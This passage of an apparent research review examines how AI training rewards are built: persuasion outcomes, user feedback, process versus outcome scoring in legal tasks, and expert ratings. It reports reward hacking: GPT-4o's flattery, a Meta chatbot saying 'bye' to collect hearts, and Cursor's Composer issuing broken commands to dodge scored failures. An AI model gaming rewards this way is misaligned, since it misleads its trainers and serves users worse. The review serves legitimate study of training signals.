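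In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found little sign that real people punish false claims, which El and Zou had suggested they might do. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A reward based on listeners' opinions therefore gives a model almost no incentive to be accurate, even when the listeners are real.

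### Whether a change of opinion lasts or leads to action

The same study randomly paired people with an AI or a human persuader. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, but its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A trainer who measures opinions at the end of a conversation would reward a change that mostly fades.

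Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI about a real petition. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a conversation about a neutral topic. But across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions had almost no relation to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05).

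Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A reward model trained on opinions would probably favour giving information. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the strategies had such similar effects on signing that noise could hide a relationship. But the researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. The right reward may therefore depend on whether a campaign is trying to win new supporters or collect signatures.

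These effects are far larger than the negligible effect Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact shortly before a general election. But participants in these experiments were paid, and few political messages get several minutes of anyone's attention. The experiments also concerned issues and petitions, not candidates with party labels, and none measured how people voted.

### Approval from chatbot users

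Chatbot users give simpler feedback, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on this feedback. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

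Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its failure how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

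An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of a similar reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to a prediction of whether the user would react with a heart. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
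|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' preferences, so it only indirectly measures what users gained. But the goodbyes are a clear case of confounding. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version that put the most weight on hearts began saying "bye" at the wrong time, including several times in a row to a user typing gibberish.

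The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone, which users may have liked. The gain was small, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

### Users who can tell whether the work succeeded

The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of people using it for their own work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues justify this mainly by arguing that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The company doesn't report whether the code had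 fewer faults.

Cursor's model learned to exploit its reward even with real users. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, instead of counting them against it, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The model was therefore influencing which of its attempts were scored. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

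Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real people are trying to get something done. That is plausible for programming, where users soon find out if the code doesn't work, but much less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users seemed to like, or for false political claims, which most listeners didn't recognise.

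## Direct comparisons of process rewards with outcome rewards

Researchers first compared process rewards with outcome rewards in mathematics. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues studied word problems in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues argued that feedback on each step produces more reliable reward models than feedback on final answers alone, according to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also released PRM800K, a dataset for training models to judge individual steps (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

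By 2026, much of this research was about combining the two. The central problem in *VeriGate* is how to add step scores without losing the reliability of an automatic check on the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares pure rewards with weighted mixtures:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here R_process is the share of steps that are correct, and λ is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Outside mathematics, many rewards that researchers call process rewards also combine step scores with an outcome reward, so the comparisons often show what the step scores add, not how well they would work alone.

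### Predicting Korean judgments issue by issue

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to litigation in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They collected 24,406 Korean district court judgments in civil and administrative cases and had a language model turn each one into a tree of issues. The plaintiff's claim and the court's order are at the top of the tree, and the arguments on which the order depended are below, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. They had to show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depended on whether the person had choked or had died of an existing condition.

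The dataset is called LEGIT, short for Legal Issue Trees. A model reads the facts and the claim, predicts the order and explains its reasoning. A second model then grades the answer out of 10:

$$S=5\cdot[\text{order correct}]+2\cdot\frac{\text{issues covered}}{N}+3\cdot\frac{\text{issues decided correctly}}{N}$$

N is the number of issues below the top of the tree. Suppose there are seven, and an answer covers five and agrees with the court on four. It earns 1.43 points for coverage and 1.71 for correctness, for a total of 3.14. If the predicted order is also right, it earns another 5 points and scores 8.14.

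Two groups of Korean lawyers independently graded answers to 44 of the cases this way. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The better AI graders agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and tended to be too generous because they mistook similar legal concepts for the same one. The lawyers had the court's conclusion in front of them for every issue, so their high agreement shows that the rubric is clear, but not that it measures good legal work.

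Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, in two ways. One version earned 10 points if it predicted the order correctly and nothing otherwise. The other earned the full score, which is a mixture with λ = 0.5. Both used GRPO with eight attempts per case, and a different AI grader marked the final test on 300 cases:

| Model | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B before training | 4.02 |
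| Trained on the order alone | 4.31 |
| Trained on the full score | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, without this training | 4.82 |
| GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models tested | 5.71 |

The test score favours the model that was trained on it. Accuracy on the order is a fairer measure, because the outcome reward depended only on the order. But the model trained on the order alone was also worse at predicting it, though Lee and colleagues don't say by how much. They trained each version only once because of the cost, and with 300 test cases, two equally good models could easily differ by four percentage points by chance.

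The extra grading also increased the training time on the same eight processors, from 18.6 hours with the order alone to 41.6 hours with the full score. A trainer with a fixed budget could have run the outcome training for twice as long.

Lee and colleagues conclude that rewarding better reasoning leads to better predictions. That may be right, but the full score also lets GRPO distinguish between attempts that get the same outcome reward. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of predicting the order correctly in a hard case. All eight attempts will fail 43% of the time, and the outcome reward then can't rank them. The full score can still rank them by the issues they covered and decided correctly. Giving the outcome-trained model many more attempts per case would help separate the two explanations.

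### What the Korean result can tell a trainer of advocates

Training on the full score made the model more accurate on the order and on individual issues, but the model covered fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues, because a wrong conclusion about a small issue damages the reasoning above it more than leaving the issue out. The scoring formula doesn't itself reward omission, since mentioning an issue can only add points. In a real lawsuit, leaving out an issue could weaken the case, because opposing counsel would look for the argument missing from the brief.

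This task has no opposing counsel. The model predicts a ruling that a court has already made, which is closer to advising a client on their chances than to arguing the case. Lee and colleagues also removed the cases in which judges have the most discretion: criminal sentencing and any judgment that mentioned damages, shares of negligence, or compensation for pain and suffering. This makes the predicted order easier to mark right or wrong, but it also removes much of the influence of the judge's taste.

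Both rewards still depend partly on the judge's taste, because the order and the rubric come from the same judgment. A model that reasons better than the court did will lose points under either reward, and a strong argument that the judge never addressed earns nothing. The language model also extracted the facts from the whole judgment. The judge wrote it after deciding the case and may have described the facts in a way that supports the decision, whereas a lawyer preparing for court has no such summary.

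### Scoring legal answers without the correct answer

In LexReward, the rubrics don't depend on what a particular court said. Cai and colleagues first had the rubrics rank answers from five language models, then trained reward models on those rankings with the Bradley–Terry objective. The reward models score a new answer without seeing the correct one. The researchers used them to train Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to imitate good answers, and compared this with an outcome reward for getting the charge, statute or amount right:

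| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | Learned rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal elements, average of five tasks | 60.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| – Finding the right statutes | 75.5 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| – Predicting the length of a sentence | 46.8 | 47.6 | 56.7 |
| – Financial calculation | 81.8 | 75.8 | 89.8 |
| Chain of reasoning, overall | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| – Statutory basis | 39.4 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
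| – Final judgment | 36.1 | 37.6 | 38.5 |

With the outcome reward, the model's final judgments in the reasoning test improved slightly while its statutory basis got worse. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that an outcome reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its conclusion, and they credit their own method's success to scoring the reasoning.

Their results support the first claim better than the second. The rubric for reasoning produced the smallest gain, 1.1 points over the outcome reward and 0.4 over no reinforcement learning. The large gain came from the rubric for legal elements, which scores the decision as well as the parties, facts and statutes, so that reward is partly a grader's opinion of the result.

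It is also unclear how much the legal rubrics contributed. Cai and colleagues tested several reward models by having each choose the best of five answers. A general-purpose model, Skywork-Qwen, did slightly better than their own model on legal elements (68.0 against 66.3) and almost as well on reasoning (50.2 against 50.5). Training a policy on Skywork-Qwen's scores would show whether the gain depends on legal criteria or only on a reward that rarely gives two answers the same score.

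### A rubric learned from successes and failures

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included the judges' discretion over sentencing that Lee and colleagues removed. Its agent predicts the applicable law, the charge and the prison term in Chinese criminal cases. It can search statutes, earlier cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, and one poor search can lead to a wrong prediction. For example, suppose a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it. Whether this is fraud or theft depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone, and a search for the elements of fraud misses that question.

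To score the searches, Yang and colleagues compared attempts at the same case with different outcomes. A language model proposed criteria that might explain the difference, such as whether a search included the amount stolen. The researchers kept a criterion if it also gave higher scores to the better attempts in pairs they had set aside. During training, they added the average score of an attempt's searches to its outcome reward, and after each round they updated the criteria using new attempts.

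The average result on the prediction tasks was 58.5 before reinforcement learning, 59.9 with the outcome reward alone and 61.5 with the search scores as well. All the versions had the same training data and number of steps. The search scores roughly doubled the gain from reinforcement learning, but the total gain was small. They raised all 12 underlying measures by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Prison terms remained hard to predict. The share of terms predicted exactly rose from 21.2% to 22.1% in cases with one defendant and from 24.0% to 25.6% in cases with several.

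Most of the benefit disappeared when the rubric was the same for every kind of search (60.2) or kept its first set of criteria throughout (60.4).

This method gets its process reward from outcomes, so it inherits some of their faults. Comparing attempts at the same case, as GRPO does, prevents an easy case from making a search look good. But it doesn't correct for the preferences of whoever decides the case. If one judge had decided all the training cases and disliked long briefs, the method would probably have produced a criterion against long briefs, and the trainer might have mistaken it for a standard of good work.

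### Turn-by-turn rewards in dialogue

The largest advantage for a process reward comes from *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,222 scenarios in which a model must manage a simulated user's emotions. Some users need comfort, while others are angry about the model's mistake or press it to do something it should refuse. After every reply, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for how upset the user is and one for how willing they are to trust and engage with the model. The final score is 0 if nothing has changed, 100 for a realistic good outcome and −100 for a breakdown.

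The outcome reward uses only the final state. The process reward for a turn is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the rise in trust, divided by 100. Zhu and colleagues subtract the dialogue's average from each turn's reward and add the rest to the GRPO score:

$$A_t=A_{\text{outcome}}+15\,(r_t-\bar r)$$

Suppose a dialogue has an outcome score of +0.5 and its four turns have process rewards of 0.05, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.03. Their average is 0.03, so the four turns get credits of 0.8, −0.25, 0.95 and 0.5. Training discourages the second reply, which made the user angrier, even though the conversation ended well. The adjustments to the outcome score add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the total.

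Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 with the outcome reward alone and +22.4 with both outcome and turn rewards. It scored only +10.0 when Zhu and colleagues added the turn rewards without subtracting the average. The gap between the two rewards was widest where a user needed comfort (−6.2 against +43.5). In Sotopia-RL, crediting every utterance with the full result also worked badly.

This process reward applies the same standard as the outcome reward. Except when the score is capped at 0 or 100, the changes at each turn add up to the total change over the conversation. The final score therefore already reflects every turn, and the process reward only shows when the score changed. That helps with credit assignment but doesn't correct a simulator that gives high scores to the wrong behavior.

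Zhu and colleagues found that two simulators each overrated the model it was based on. Otherwise, the simulators ranked models in closely matching order, and people's rankings were similar but not the same. With a simulator not used in training, the fully trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7, so much of what it learned carried over. They didn't report testing the outcome-trained version with this second simulator, so it is unclear how much of the 27-point gap between the two rewards would remain if a different simulator were used.

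### Why steps and results are less closely linked outside mathematics

In mathematics, a trainer may not need step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to check finished solutions. The model reasons about a solution, marks each step right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only that last prediction earns a reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first faulty step rose from 60.3 to 85.2. An earlier model trained on human step labels from PRM800K scored 56.5, though it used a different base model.

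The method worked less well for agents that search the web or use software tools. Three models' average accuracy at finding an agent's first mistake rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information about which steps are right, Y, that the model's written reasoning, Z, adds to the model's first reading, R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the result, D, after that first reading. The next term depends on P_e, how often the model predicts the result wrongly. The last term is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even with the correct label for every step.

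In a mathematical proof, the last term is close to zero, because a solution has the right answer if all its steps are correct. If both results are equally likely after the first reading and the model's final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the steps. An agent, however, can fail without making any obviously wrong move, for example by stopping before it has enough evidence, so knowing that each step was valid leaves the result uncertain.

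In a contest, the opponent and the judge add to that uncertainty. Suppose half of all briefs are sound and win 70% of the time, and the other half are poor and win 30%. Knowing which kind a brief is still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. Someone who knows only the brief's quality will also predict the verdict wrongly at least 30% of the time, which subtracts another 0.88 bits. The right side is then 1 − 0.88 − 0.88 = −0.76, so the inequality guarantees nothing. A model trained to predict verdicts might still learn to recognise sound briefs, but it could also learn to recognise lenient judges.

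Even in mathematics, one model learned a shortcut. As Qwen2.5-7B got better at predicting whether a solution was wrong, its ability to find the faulty step rose and then fell. A trainer who looked only at the predictions would have missed the decline.

### Scoring process and outcome separately

All these rewards end up as one number for each attempt or turn. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two scores. Its verifier, an AI grader for agents that operate web browsers, gives a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked and a yes or no for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process and fail on outcome.

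The difference depends on what the agent could control. A sold-out product or a closed business doesn't reduce the process score, but choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt does. This resembles the separate tests of conduct and effect in *Strickland*.

Process and outcome scores often disagree. On one set of web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded on process in 63.5% of attempts and on outcome in 39.9%. In at least 23.6% of attempts, therefore, the agent worked well but failed, and an outcome reward would have counted all of those attempts against it.

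Rosset and colleagues also found ways to make the rubric more reliable. The grader writes it before seeing the attempt, because otherwise it tends to invent criteria that suit whatever the agent did. It also avoids penalizing the agent twice for one mistake. LEGIT does not prevent this. A wrong answer on a small issue often makes the answers to the issues above it wrong too, so a single error can lose points several times.

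People found process harder to judge than outcome. Pairs of annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for process, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The verifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. It marked only 1% of failed attempts as successes in one dataset and 8% in another, but it missed nearly a third of real successes.

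Rosset and colleagues built the verifier to evaluate agents and didn't compare training on its two scores. Adapting it to contests would also be difficult, because a judge's dislike of long briefs isn't visible the way a login page is in a screenshot. The verifier would need the judge's record, or other judges' verdicts on the same brief, to determine what the advocate could control.

### When process rewards have won, and the experiment still to run

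Process rewards have done best when the outcome reward gave the policy little to learn from, either because the policy often failed or because one score covered a long conversation. In these cases, the step scores also came from a source at least as informative as the final result, such as the court's own reasoning or the simulator's record of the user's mood. Except in LexReward, the winning reward still included the final result. This is good evidence for adding step scores to the outcome reward, but much weaker evidence for replacing it.

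None of these comparisons included an opponent trying to win or varied the decider during training. Jia and colleagues' theorem gives only a weak guarantee for long arguments in free text, so it doesn't settle how process and outcome rewards compare there. An experiment could, and the simulators described earlier already provide most of what it would need.

A trainer would have several copies of one model write briefs for the same simulated cases, with each copy arguing both sides. One group of copies would train on verdicts, one on verdicts minus a baseline for the case, opponent and judge, one on a rubric, and one on both verdicts and the rubric. The opponents would range from weak to strong. Several AI judges from different companies would decide the cases, and the trainer would reserve other judges and opponents for the final test. Each group should get the same computing time, including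 grading time, because LEGIT's rubric training took more than twice as long as its outcome training.

The main measure would be the win rate against the new opponents, as decided by the new judges. If the policy trained on verdicts won more often than the one trained on process rewards under the training judges, but less often under the new judges, it would have learned the training judges' tastes. The trainer should also compare the groups after different amounts of training, because which reward works better may change as verdicts accumulate.

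A simulator could supply the roughly 1,560 test contests per policy needed to detect a five-point gain, but repeating the training would cost more. If final win rates typically differ by two percentage points between runs with the same reward, five runs with each reward would reliably detect a gap of about 3.5 points between rewards. With one run per reward, as in LEGIT, the gap would have to be about 8 points.

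## Whether expert ratings are a better guide than results

Most of the process rewards compared so far came from rubrics or AI graders. A trainer could instead pay experts to rate the work. Whether this works better than using results depends on how much the experts agree, whether their ratings predict who wins, and whether they recognise good work that loses. Experts can agree and still predict poorly. For example, ten lawyers might all admire a brief and be wrong about how a jury would respond to it.

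### How far legal experts agree

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade open-ended legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that graders always agree and 0 means that their grades have nothing in common. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two figures:

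$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here r is the reliability of one rater and r_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. With r = 0.58, the average of three professors' ratings would have a reliability of 0.81, and the average of seven would exceed 0.90. More recently, three blind reviewers of solutions to German legal cases had a single-rater reliability of 0.63, so the reliability of their average should be about 0.84.

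The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so it doesn't account for mistakes they share. Nagl cites evidence that grades rise with an answer's length, its legal jargon and the legibility of the handwriting. A panel of 17 raters who all favor long answers will be very reliable and still overrate them.

The gap between the highest and lowest marks can make markers seem to disagree more than they do, because it tends to widen as more people mark the same script. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script on a scale of 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. If the marks follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of just under 2 points, and two markers picked at random would typically differ by about 2 points.

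Experts agree more when they rate an answer in parts. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), two legal experts rated answers on a five-point scale, then rated each legal point in an answer separately. Their agreement on correctness was 11% higher with the second method. Lawyers using LEGIT's issue-by-issue rubric agreed even more closely, though they could mark against the court's conclusions.

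Raters can also cut corners. *BriefMe* (2025), a test of how well AI assists with legal briefs, found only limited consensus among its expert raters. Some gave generic reasons that had nothing to do with the text, and the researchers suspected that they had used AI. A trainer who pays for expert ratings could therefore get a language model's ratings instead. High-stakes exams guard against careless marking by mixing in answers whose scores are already known, and a trainer could cheaply do the same.

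### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Some disagreement comes from raters who see the same strengths and weaknesses but mark more harshly or generously than others. Nagl reports that these differences persist even when everyone uses the same rubric. If raters score some of the same work, a trainer can measure the differences and remove them.

Suppose three raters mark three briefs out of 100, with two raters for each brief:

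| Brief | Lenient rater | Middle rater | Severe rater | Raw average | Corrected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 64 | 58 | 61 | 64 |
| B | 66 | | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 68 | 62 | | 65 | 62 |

Brief C has the highest raw average, but the severe rater never marked it. The middle rater gave brief A 6 points more than the severe rater did, and the lenient rater gave brief C 6 points more than the middle rater did. The lenient rater gave brief B 12 points more than the severe rater did, which matches the sum of those two gaps. Subtracting 6 points from the lenient rater's marks and adding 6 to the severe rater's makes the two marks for each brief equal, and brief A then has the highest mark.

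Real marks contain noise, so the corrected figures won't match exactly. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which the measurement specialist John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, finds the values that fit best. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it works in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=q_i-g_c-h_j-f_k$$

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, q is the quality of brief i, g is the difficulty of criterion c, h is the harshness of rater j, and f is the extra difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to k. If q is 1 and both g and f are zero, a harsh rater (h = 0.5) choosing between k − 1 and k picks k 62% of the time, while a lenient rater (h = −0.5) picks it 82% of the time.

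The estimates depend on all the raters being linked by overlapping work, as in comparisons of lawyers. The model also treats each rater as equally harsh on every brief, so it doesn't correct for a rater who dislikes only long ones.

People also differ in how often they choose a neutral rating. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot answers, with "neutral" as an option. How often a person chose "neutral" when judging helpfulness correlated at 0.73 with how often they chose it when judging harmlessness. That looks like a stable habit, but only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

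A simpler remedy is to have each rater compare two briefs for the same side of the same case. The rater's harshness then applies to both and cancels out. Nagl cites a study of legal answers written at three levels of quality, in which comparing answers in pairs ranked them more accurately than scoring them with a rubric.

### One decider and no repeat

A trial fills in only one cell of a row in the table. If brief A had gone only to the severe rater and brief C only to the lenient one, the marks would be 58 and 68 and would not show that A is the better brief. Court records have the same problem, and they give only a win or a loss instead of a mark. Random assignment can show how severe a judge is on average, but not how a second judge would have ruled on the same motion.

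A verdict is also a noisier measure than an expert's grade. In the earlier example, where sound briefs won 70% of the time and poor ones 30%, the brief's quality accounts for 16% of the variation in results, a reliability of 0.16. By the Spearman–Brown formula, seven or eight independent verdicts on the same brief would be needed to match the reliability of a single law professor's grade, 0.58, though the comparison is only rough because the professors were grading exam essays. A few professors can therefore do better than a court if they measure what the trainer cares about, but a simulator that produces dozens of verdicts per brief removes their advantage in reliability.

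### Justice Blackmun's grades

The US Supreme Court is an exception to the rule of one decider, since up to nine justices hear the same argument and vote on the case. Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers in his private notes. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) uses these grades to test whether the quality of a lawyer's argument affects the justices' final votes. Ideology could also explain the votes, because a conservative justice may vote for the conservative side however well its lawyer speaks. But the grades still predicted the votes after the researchers controlled for ideology.

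This is the best evidence that an expert's rating of advocacy is related to real results. But Blackmun was one of the people the lawyers were trying to persuade, as the political scientist Jeffrey Lax pointed out in The Monkey Cage's *more on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (2012). If a good argument moved Blackmun, his grade partly reflects how far it moved him, so the grades exaggerate the differences between arguments. Lax thought this would make the estimated effect of argument quality on votes too small. Suppose two arguments truly differ by one point, but Blackmun's grades put them two points apart. If the better argument raises a colleague's chance of voting for that side by 10 percentage points, the estimated effect will be only 5 percentage points for each point of the grade.

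The merits of the case could bias the estimate in the other direction. A lawyer with the law on their side can more easily answer the justices' questions well, and is also more likely to win their votes. Blackmun's grade would then predict his colleagues' votes even if the oral argument had no effect on them. Controlling for ideology doesn't remove this bias, and neither does leaving out Blackmun's own vote, because his colleagues read the same papers.

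Blackmun's grades therefore have some of the same faults as verdicts when used for training. For example, an advocate can get a higher grade for being given a strong case. A rater outside the court could avoid this by comparing several versions of the argument for one side, whereas Blackmun normally heard only one.

### Professionals who predict what will persuade

Campaign consultants make a living from knowing which messages persuade other people. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested that knowledge using 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt and legalising marijuana. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), practitioners had used these messages in places such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians'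 social media accounts.

The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. They measured each message's effect by comparing the opinions of people who read it with those of people who read none. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

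Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how much messages persuade people in general, but after the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

That allowance is the right one for a trainer. Suppose three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and somebody predicts 11, 12 and 13. The predictions are far too high, but they put the messages in the right order, and subtracting a baseline removes the excess. Getting the order wrong does hurt training, and the professionals had almost no advantage in ordering the messages correctly.

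Two features of the study may make the practitioners look worse than they are. The experiment produced 67,215 observations, fewer than 400 per message, so the measured effects are noisy and even a perfect forecaster would have gotten some of them wrong. But this noise affects both groups alike, so it can't explain why experience made no difference. Professionals had also already chosen all the messages for use. Practitioners may be good at rejecting terrible messages but poor at ranking the rest. A policy early in training writes many terrible messages, so expert ratings could help at first and lose their value as the writing improves.

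Experts did better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, studied forecasts about ways of strengthening support for democracy. In statistical terms, the title means that academics were better at recognising measures that don't work, and practitioners at recognising those that do. Practitioners' ratings would then reward more of the effective messages than academics' ratings would, but also more of the ineffective ones.

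Audiences may still be predictable despite the poor forecasts. The small model trained on Upworthy readers' clicks succeeded, which suggests that measured reactions provide information that professional experience doesn't, although its task was easier because the headlines in each pair had clearly different click rates. If the aim is to move a particular audience, a trainer should test messages on that audience before paying experts to predict its reactions.

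### Why raters should not know the result

Expert ratings are supposed to add information that the result leaves out, but they add less if the raters know who won. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that people rate the same decision as worse when it turned out badly.

In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The doctor's decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

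Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. This probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions of a case and many remembered their earlier answer. The question stated the risk, which ruled out *hindsight bias*, in which people who know what happened come to think it was always likely. People rating real work could be swayed both by hindsight bias and by the outcome itself.

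Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were higher after a success than after a failure, by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. At that size, someone told of a success gives a higher rating than someone told of a failure roughly 70% to 80% of the time. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64. Asking raters to ignore the result, much as the Supreme Court asks judges to do in *Strickland*, therefore won't solve the trainer's problem.

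The bias is large enough to reverse a training signal. Suppose a rater who doesn't know the verdicts gives the careful losing brief from the opening example 1.5 and the thin winning brief 1.0. If a rater who knows the verdicts adds 0.7 points for a win, the thin brief comes out 0.2 ahead. A trainer who then adds the verdict to that rating counts the verdict twice.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. A rater who doesn't know what the lawyer knew can reasonably suspect that a disaster had warning signs. When the rater has all the relevant information, the outcome adds nothing. Raters should therefore get the whole file as it stood on the day the lawyer filed the brief, and nothing from later. The trainer already has the verdict and can give it whatever weight the evidence supports, whereas a rater who knows the verdict lets it affect the rating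 by an unknown amount that differs from person to person.

Raters should also work separately, because graders tend to move towards a mark they have already seen. Hiding the verdict won't help if raters recognise a famous case. The participants in these experiments were students and online workers judging medical decisions, so the bias may be larger or smaller in lawyers judging briefs. Hiding a verdict is easy enough to be worth doing either way.

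### Good work that loses

German examination law has rules for crediting good reasoning that does not lead to the expected answer. Nagl explains that an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if it differs from the model answer. The examiner may still give it fewer points than a stronger argument. The examiner also must not deduct marks again for later reasoning that is faulty only because of an earlier mistake.

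Expert ratings can record distinctions that a verdict can't. When an appeal splits the judges, both sides usually have a defensible position, and an expert can give both briefs high marks, whereas an outcome reward gives one advocate 1 and the other 0. If a brief misreads one statute but reasons well from there, an expert can take off marks for the misreading and credit the rest, which also shows the trainer which part of the text to discourage.

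Experts can also check things that a judge may overlook. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two students checked every legal provision that the AI answers cited.

These are reasons to expect that ratings contain something results miss. To measure how much, researchers would need briefs that experts had rated blind, verdicts on those briefs from several judges, and a third standard, such as a later check of every factual and legal claim. The ratings would be adding information about quality if they predicted which briefs passed the check better than the verdicts did, but if they predicted only what other experts liked, training on them would replace the judge's preferences with those of a profession.

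### Blind grading of AI work, and training on it

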